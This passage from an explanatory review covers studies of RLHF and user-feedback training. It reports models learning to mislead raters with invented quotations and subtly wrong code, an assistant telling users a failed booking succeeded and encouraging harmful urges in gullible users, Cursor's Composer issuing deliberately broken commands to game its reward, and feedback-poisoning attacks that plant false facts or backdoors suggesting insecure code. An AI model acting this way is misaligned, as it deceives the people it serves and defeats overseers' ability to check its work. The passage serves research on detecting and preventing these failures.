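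For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise.

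Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the programs on their own tests. For a verdict given with full confidence, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing.

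| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false approval rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so its rise means the later wrong answers were more convincing than the earlier ones.

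The rates before RLHF mainly reflect the difficulty of the tasks and time pressure. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, and these raters had three. People without a time limit had produced the official answers, so humans could answer the questions. Time pressure can't explain the rise after RLHF, because the time limits stayed the same. Raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so the rise was not caused by a few gullible people.

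The 58.5% error rate is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. About half of the reading answers were correct, so an error rate above 50% implies that raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones. In the terms of the theory, this is a positive reward gap for wrong answers. Training the model again on these verdicts would push it towards error.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

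Wen and colleagues read the raters' written reasons to find out what had changed. Both versions of the reading model produced made-up evidence, but some of the earlier version's was nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, both versions produced arguments for the same wrong answer about open-access journals. The version trained with RLHF included made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the rater replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The earlier version's arguments also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the problem easy to notice. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to see.

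Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater tried. The rater approved one of these programs, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but caught the earlier model's attempt at the same problem, which passed 58.3%. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead. They contained fewer of the obvious slips that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

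The paper suggests that the model may have learned to predict the raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that easy tests resemble one another. Training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, so those programs were likely to pass the easy tests that raters wrote. Either way, the raters were deceived, because a thorough test would have changed their verdicts.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false approval rate rose much less. Raters on the reading task often chose "unsure", because this training rewarded the right answer without rewarding a good argument for it. Raters on the programming task became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct. The models therefore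 became misleading because wrong answers could earn the original reward, not because of PPO alone.

They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the wrong answers. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, against 50% for guessing, at identifying the flawed programs of a backdoored model from *Sleeper Agents*. On the model trained with ordinary RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a trigger switches a backdoored model into a distinct state, which a probe can find. A model that has gradually learned to make convincing mistakes has no such trigger, and it may contain no internal sign that a particular answer is wrong.

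### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind these results and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage. Both scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true.

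The policy also received little of the passage, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. It classified 89% of those in the training set and 86% of those in the validation set as insufficient. When they repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The lack of improvement in correctness on the reading task is unsurprising, since the model usually had no means of finding the right answer.

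The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced LLaMA-2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. Training is much less likely to teach a model to defend wrong answers when the model can find the right one and gets a higher reward for it.

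In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance without falling, and they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared. That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires the training reward to rise while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues had made the weaker claim that approval rises much more than correctness, which is compatible with a run in which the reward rises and accuracy hardly moves. The re-run had no human raters, so it couldn't show whether the answers had also become more misleading. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model.

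In a reply included in the critique, the original team says that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and that they neither instructed the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the passage because real raters in a hurry can't check a long article against every answer. They also point out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. But the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing passage, and it presents the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. One reader of the LessWrong version of the critique objected in a comment that they hadn't understood the work as an artificial demonstration, and that the papers citing it hadn't treated it as one either.

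The reply is right that hurried raters check very little, but a rater with the passage on screen can look up at least one suspicious quotation, and some would catch an invented one. The reward model could not look up quotations, so training did not penalise the policy for inventing them. The reading experiment is therefore best read as a test of what happens when nobody checks the source. Its human results are still informative, because people with the passage in front of them did approve more of the wrong answers after RLHF. The critique does give reason to doubt how readily a better-built pipeline would produce such answers. The programming result is stronger, because the training reward there was based on running the programs and failed in much the same way as the raters did.

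### Confident wording hides errors

Raters can also miss wrong answers from a model that hasn't been trained against their judgement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked each response for several kinds of error, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error.

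| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The first row shows how much raters miss even without special wording. Checking facts is slow, and people paid by the item have little reason to be thorough. The other two rows show the effect of tone. The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative responses, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The cautious responses had the fewest errors but drew the most complaints.

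The exact figures are uncertain. The sample covered five styles of response, so each percentage in the last column is based on only about 60 responses, and the researchers knew what they were hoping to find. But the gap for authoritative responses, 2.2% against 24.6%, is too wide for sampling error alone to explain.

A separate group rated the same responses for overall quality from 1 to 5. Their scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This may reflect a bias towards confident writing, but it could also mean that better responses tend to sound more confident. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would penalise such refusals more than wrong answers.

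Hosking and colleagues also gave raters some responses that had been written for a different prompt. Raters marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, which the mismatch did not affect. A poor first impression seems to have influenced their other judgements. This is bias in the strict sense, because raters could see everything they needed to judge whether a response contradicted itself.

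It is less clear whether RLHF makes models more assertive. LLaMA-2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. But the models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Research on rater bias has concentrated on agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from those features:

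$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, while αᵢ measures how much raters value that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so agreement alone was far from enough to decide a rater's choice. The analysis doesn't show whether the users were wrong, so some of the agreement that raters favoured may have been correct.

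In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to Anthropic's data, to Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

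In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. In the other comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable. The preference for agreeable responses was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter.

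The results were different when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. So the bias isn't fixed, and developers may be able to reduce it by changing who the raters are and what they ask them. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison can't show which change would help.

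Even a weak average preference can matter after optimisation, as in the worked example about insecure scripts. If agreeableness alone decided the non-tied comparisons in Anthropic's data, and the reward model learned this perfectly, RLHF at an optimisation strength of 5 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable kind of response by (35.5/24.9)⁵, or about 5.9. A kind of response that began at 10% would reach about 40%, or only about 15% with the Community Alignment figures. These are upper estimates, because agreeable responses probably have other qualities that raters like. A reward model that learns to score agreement highly from cases where the user was right may also do so where the user is wrong.

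Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier research in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which texts they labelled as toxic.

#### Persuasion is a different problem

Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a response that corrected a misconception and one that argued for it. They used 266 misconceptions, collected five judgements on each, and told raters not to look anything up. Raters usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

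This experiment mainly shows how well people resist persuasion, though it is often cited as evidence that they like flattery. The raters were judging somebody else's belief, so the false response didn't flatter them. The researchers had also told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. Some raters may have already shared the misconception, but most who chose the false response were probably misled by it or knew too little to judge.

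The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 was easier to fool. It preferred the deceptive response to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This partly reflects a reasonable preference for explanations over blunt remarks. But even when the correction explained the mistake, the reward model preferred the deceptive response for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. When it chose the best of 4,096 attempts at a deceptive response, the chosen answer was untruthful for about 75% of those misconceptions. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%.

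### When raters agree with one another

The experiments also support the warning that raters can agree closely and still be wrong. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters scored 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The researchers consider both figures good, but the crowdworkers found far fewer factual errors than they did.

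Suppose a fifth of responses contain an error, each rater spots only one error in five, and no rater flags a correct response. Two raters working independently would then agree on about 94% of responses, although each would miss most of the errors.

The figures from Wen and colleagues suggest that raters make the same mistakes. On the programming task, two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but a rater's verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness. If raters agreed only because each was partly tracking the truth, the correlation between them would be about 0.49², or 0.24. Most of their agreement must come from something else, probably that they all tried similar simple tests. Raters' verdicts also correlated more strongly with the automatic reward based on two easy tests (0.59) than with true correctness.

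Raters who let a chatbot judge for them create a similar problem, because the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes for all of them. Little direct evidence shows how common this is in preference labelling. While screening programmers, Wen and colleagues caught some who submitted evaluations in the style of ChatGPT. They dismissed these and careless raters, keeping 10 of the 20 they had hired, but don't say how many had used AI. They also disabled copying in the programming interface so that raters couldn't easily paste the code into a chatbot. For the reading task, they removed 10 of 45 recruits, particularly those who agreed with the model blindly. The study's false approval rates therefore come from raters who had passed a test of care and accuracy, and unscreened raters with the same time limits would probably approve more wrong answers.

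### From 7B models to the models of 2026

None of these experiments had people judge the output of a 2026 model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to one. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had 7 billion parameters, and the reading model was guessing most of the time. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment with a slightly newer model and different prompts, accuracy didn't fall, even with the passages still cut. Results that change so easily can't predict how a much larger model will behave.

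A more capable model gives fewer wrong answers, but they may be harder to spot, so the share of its answers that are both wrong and approved can fall or rise. Suppose a weak model is wrong half the time and raters approve 41% of its wrong answers, as they did in the reading task before RLHF. About 20% of its answers are then both wrong and approved. If a stronger model is wrong only 5% of the time, the share falls to 4% even if raters approve 80% of its wrong answers. On tasks so hard that the stronger model is also wrong half the time, the same 80% approval rate raises the share to 40%.

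It is plausible that raters approve a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, although nobody has measured this for current systems. The raters in these experiments relied on obvious flaws, such as an argument that contradicts itself or a program that crashes on the first test. Better models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so their remaining mistakes are harder to notice. Longer work also takes longer to check. These raters could not reliably judge a single competition program in ten minutes, and a program that would take a skilled person a day to write needs far more time than that.

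In the experiments, models trained on complete tests or known answers misled raters much less, and giving the reward model the passage greatly improved accuracy. These results suggest that the size of the problem for a 2026 model depends heavily on how much of its training rewards work that a person or a test has checked. Developers can also give raters an AI critic that points out possible errors, which makes it more useful to measure the false approval rate before and after adding the critic.

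## Experiments that train models on users' approval

Users who press a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions. They often have a stake in the answer, and the conversation may contain a good deal of information about them. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments judged answers to other people's questions, and the model had no information about the raters. Training on users' ratings may teach a model to please users in ways that harm them, and a malicious user may press the button to teach the model something false.

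### Four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the first danger. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, the user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or stealing, and wants support for it.
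- In booking-assistance, the user asks for a flight, a hotel, a table or an event ticket. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this.
- In action-advice, the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, the user's wording reveals their opinion.

Language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these conversations with KTO, generated new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

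The assistant learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy-talk, it encouraged whatever the user wanted to do. One published reply praises a pharmacist's plan to sell her employer's medicines to pay for lottery tickets. In action-advice, it left out the drawbacks of an action, and more users went ahead with it. In political-questions, it was agreeable from the start and came to endorse even extreme views.

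When the booking tool failed, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error log, except that a language model takes the place of the theoretical rater. The user in the booking task is a deceived rater, whereas the gambler in therapy-talk is a biased one who can read the whole reply and still likes it.

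The speed is surprising because the original model almost never behaved this way outside action-advice, which left training few examples to reinforce. The feedback loop between rounds of training probably explains it. If a behaviour starts at 0.1% and each round multiplies its odds by five, it reaches 76% after five rounds. The first approved replies also don't have to be extreme, since a slightly more indulgent answer than usual can earn a slightly higher rating.

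The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the training, in which models only imitated the best-rated conversations, produced similar results more slowly. The problem therefore isn't specific to one model or to KTO.

### Two users in a hundred

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues consider this unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would value a hard truth, so they divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of encouragement, and the notes with their messages described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users approved of sound advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving the other 98% appropriate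 advice.

The theory explains why a small minority can have this effect. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 4 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 4 with anyone else. If the assistant couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would lower its average rating by 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.84 points, and training would remove the behaviour. But the notes are part of the prompt, and the covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, so the reward gap is +4 for prompts that describe a gameable user.

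This training creates a backdoor without an attacker planting one, and the user's profile triggers it. The profile doesn't have to mention gullibility. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only other difference between them and the rest was that they preferred red to blue. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles described users' character. In another experiment, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the assistant could identify gameable users only from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

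The labelling rule may also have given the minority more influence. The algorithm, as Williams and colleagues describe it, ranks all of a round's conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as positive examples. A group that takes part in 2% of conversations could therefore supply up to 32% of the positive examples. Real feedback can also overrepresent a minority, because most people never give any. If 2% of users give feedback ten times as often as everyone else, they supply about 17% of it.

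Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. However, Williams and colleagues mention that when raters write the prompts themselves, as in Anthropic's public dataset, their messages can reveal what they would like to hear.

### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed public safety data, including Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

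Sanderson and colleagues had removed a backdoor with comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset. That may have worked because nothing in their honest training rewarded the bad behaviour, whereas here users approved of it again in every round. General safety examples also contain no notes about gullible users, so they never directly contradict what the assistant learns from those users.

In the other approach, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and discarded harmful ones before training. The researchers tested three versions, giving the model a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

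In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise as a fault. The researchers had shown the judge the failed tool call and told it that the user could not see the call and that hiding an error was deceptive. Many evasive conversations still passed the filter, as did many manipulative ones in action-advice.

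In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still became harmful, which surprised Williams and colleagues. It had trained only on borderline replies that the judge considered acceptable. Filtering removes the worst examples but doesn't change what earns users' approval. The assistant probably became harmful because the remaining replies still leaned toward what users reward, and training on them moved it further in that direction.

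### Why standard tests noticed so little

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Training on users' approval often left the scores unchanged, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's.

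The assistant never saw the same opening message twice in training, and its habits carried over to kinds of conversation it hadn't trained on. For example, a model trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings. But the tests can miss even a general habit of telling people what they want to hear, because they include no troubled users looking for permission and no tools that fail without the user seeing it.

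Adding safety data made this worse. In therapy-talk, it improved the test scores without reducing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was solved. AI judges could recognise the more obvious harm when they read conversations like those used in training, but normally only the company that did the training would have such conversations. Outsiders would have to guess which users to imitate.

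Reading the model's reasoning was not a simple remedy either. The researchers instructed a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its motives before replying. They gave it two versions of a restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction, who differed only in two character traits. It told the dependent version to take the drug to get through his shifts, and urged the more reflective one to find another way. In its written reasoning, it justified the harmful reply by the man's need to keep his job, and almost all the harmful replies came with a similar appeal to the user's welfare. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that they used an extreme instruction to draw out these explanations.

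### Do real users reward bad replies?

Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how real people would rate these conversations. Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to like, so they created the positive reward gap themselves. They also made the booking tool fail every time and, in action-advice, had users enjoy the result of taking the harmful action. They accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but argue that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and that the 2% result requires only a few users to give such feedback. Testing the harmful models on real people would also have been unethical.

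The defence is reasonable but limited. The experiment is good evidence of what training does with such feedback, but it can't show how common that feedback is. Other studies cover real users.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. The share of thumbs-up was above average for all three kinds, and also for conversations where the user had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average where the user had acted on the model's words or judgements, often because those users expressed regret. Deceived raters would behave in the same way, approving of responses until they discovered the harm.

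These data can't show that users approved because of the harmful element, since each rating applied to a whole conversation and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a better reply. The researchers also tested an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out this kind of behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring responses (best-of-N selection) made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common. A bias in users' ratings therefore need not carry over fully to the reward model a company trains with.

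People may also fail to notice that a model is steering them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave advice while pursuing a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful.

#### Training on hearts

Companies train models on users' reactions, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew for sycophancy in 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared versions on at least a million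 live prompts each.

When training gave hearts a heavy weight, the model received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a lighter weight, it received 9.7% more and helpfulness fell by 4%. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

The heavily trained model also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model repeated its farewell at every turn. This is far milder than anything in therapy-talk, but Han and colleagues also rewarded safety and helpfulness, and optimised for hearts much less single-mindedly than Williams and colleagues did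 for ratings.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, provides a closer parallel to the booking assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company retrains its Composer model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. Composer also learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding examples with broken commands.

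Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less convincing for personal advice, where the user may be pleased with a bad answer for months.

### One user who rewards a falsehood

The users in these studies rated replies sincerely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious user with only an ordinary account.

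The user words a request so that the model sometimes gives a true statement and sometimes a false one, and approves only the false version. This wording raises the false version's base frequency p to around one half, where the theory's factor p(1 − p) is largest. In tests of this step, the false version appeared in 43% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5, 47% from Qwen2.5-7B and 68% from Zephyr-7B. It was unclear whether approval in such a contrived conversation would affect answers to ordinary questions.

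To find out, they trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated responses, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset. The falsehoods were about made-up animals and financial news. In a separate test, the attacker rewarded code that switches off the certificate check, the same fault as in response A. The researchers then tested the model without the contrived request, both by giving it answers to choose from and by letting it write its own.

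| What the attacker rewarded | Chosen in multiple choice | Written in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal is real | 51–65%, up from 5% | Model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model kept its original answers |
| Code without the certificate check | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the attack. The upper figure for the made-up animal comes from a version in which the attacker's prompts also included the question users would later ask.

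The multiple-choice results overstate the danger. When the model can choose only between a true and a false statement, a modest shift in preference can change its answer. Getting a model to write the false statement unprompted is much harder, as Wu and colleagues also found when their models preferred a planted response without often producing it. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10–40% of them poisoned, and the models still did not learn to state the false facts in open-ended answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. A single user would be unlikely to supply 5,000 ratings unnoticed, and even less likely to supply half of a company's feedback.

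The difficulty seems to be getting the model to carry the falsehood over from the contrived request to ordinary questions. Users can't put false answers to plain questions directly into the data, but when the researchers did so, 200 poisoned examples were enough for the model to choose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and write it in 93% of open-ended ones.

The insecure code is the more serious result, because it appeared in answers that the model wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily strengthen a habit based on what a model has already learned than replace that learning with something new. This is consistent with the experiments on base frequency, since the model's earlier training data probably contained many examples of code without the check, but it contained nothing about the made-up animal.

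The researchers also repeated the experiment on made-up animals with DPO. They report an effect of 11% in multiple choice, measured against the untrained model, and 5% in open-ended answers. This shows that the attack has some effect under DPO, but the multiple-choice effect was several times smaller than under KTO. The results therefore don't support their claims that the two effects are comparable and that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method.

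### Users who correct the code

Some products collect more than approval. A coding assistant may save and train on the user's corrected version of its suggestion, which gives an attacker far more control. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in an earlier study, *FDI* (short for "feedback data injection"), on a code-completion system they built from public software.

They divided about 394,000 pieces of code into five batches and trained a 350-million-parameter model on one batch after another, as a company might with new feedback. They hid malicious corrections in the last batch to plant three backdoors. In response to a trigger in the user's code, the model would suggest an obsolete security protocol, display an advertisement, or install a malicious package with a misspelled name. The table shows how often each backdoor worked:

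| Poisoned share of the batch | Approximate number | Insecure protocol | Advertisement | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 69% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| 1% | 850 | 100% | 99.6% | 99% |

Nine corrections can have this much effect because the attacker writes the malicious code and the model learns it through supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore shows how vulnerable a feedback channel can be, but gives little evidence of how many false thumbs-ups an attacker would need.

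The backdoors weakened when the attacker stopped poisoning the data. When Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of only the first batch, two of the three backdoors disappeared after one clean batch and the third after two. When they poisoned 1% of it, two backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean batches, and the third, an advertisement, appeared 31% of the time. Poisoning the fifth batch restored all three, so an attacker with an account could keep a backdoor working by occasionally poisoning another batch.

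Existing methods for finding malicious training data didn't help. The researchers tested three of them on a batch in which 1% of the examples were poisoned. At most 1.4% of the examples these methods flagged were malicious, little better than the 1% expected from picking at random. Two of the methods also discarded more than a third of a clean batch.

Feedback can cause harm without any training. Sun and colleagues also attacked a system that stores corrected answers and adds similar ones to later prompts. The system accepted 88 of their 94 malicious examples, which changed the model's output for between 0.6% and 8.8% of related requests, depending on the attack and the search method. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) covers AI agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions while the model stays fixed, so a backdoor would be in the instructions. It cites an attack called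 SkillJack, in which poisoned experiences became reusable instructions that still worked after the original records were removed.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Hillel and colleagues conclude that one user's false ratings can still influence a model when mixed with everybody else's, because success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data. With 200 poisoned examples among 1,800 clean ones, the model chose the false financial news 81% of the time. It still did so 73% of the time with 100 among 10,000, where the poisoned share was about a tenth as large.

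This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about one kind of falsehood, which the model chose 34% of the time without poisoning. In open-ended answers, even 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 didn't establish a false fact.

Rando and Tramèr had to falsify 5% of the labels before PPO produced a backdoor. Their dataset always contained about 42,500 comparisons, so the number of false labels rose with the share, and we can't tell from their experiment which one mattered. The same is true of Sun and colleagues' results. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the number mattered, but they poisoned pretraining text rather than ratings.

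Whether clean data weakens the attack probably depends on what the data contain. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean feedback on other subjects doesn't cancel the attacker's signal, because it doesn't push the model in the opposite direction. For example, ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays don't train the model to reject a false headline. In Rando and Tramèr's data, by contrast, the honest labels worked directly against the attack.

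If this is right, an attacker would have the best chance with a subject few other users ask about. On a popular subject, honest users would see the false answer and vote it down, and the attacker would have to match their votes. Sun and colleagues estimate that 0.01% of the feedback corresponds to about ten accounts in a system with 100,000 contributing users. In a system with a million, the attacker would need about a hundred accounts if the attack depends on the share of feedback that is poisoned, but still only ten if it depends on the amount.

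## What has been observed in deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers know which labels are false and can train the model again without them. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because companies keep their labels and reward models private. Public evidence about deployed systems comes mostly from company statements, journalists and workers. It gives good reason to think that users' approval made one very popular model worse, and it reveals many weak points in the supply of ratings, but it rarely proves that particular ratings caused a particular behaviour.

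### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every chat, to limit the damage. On 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

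OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said that it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' feedback probably amplified the shift.

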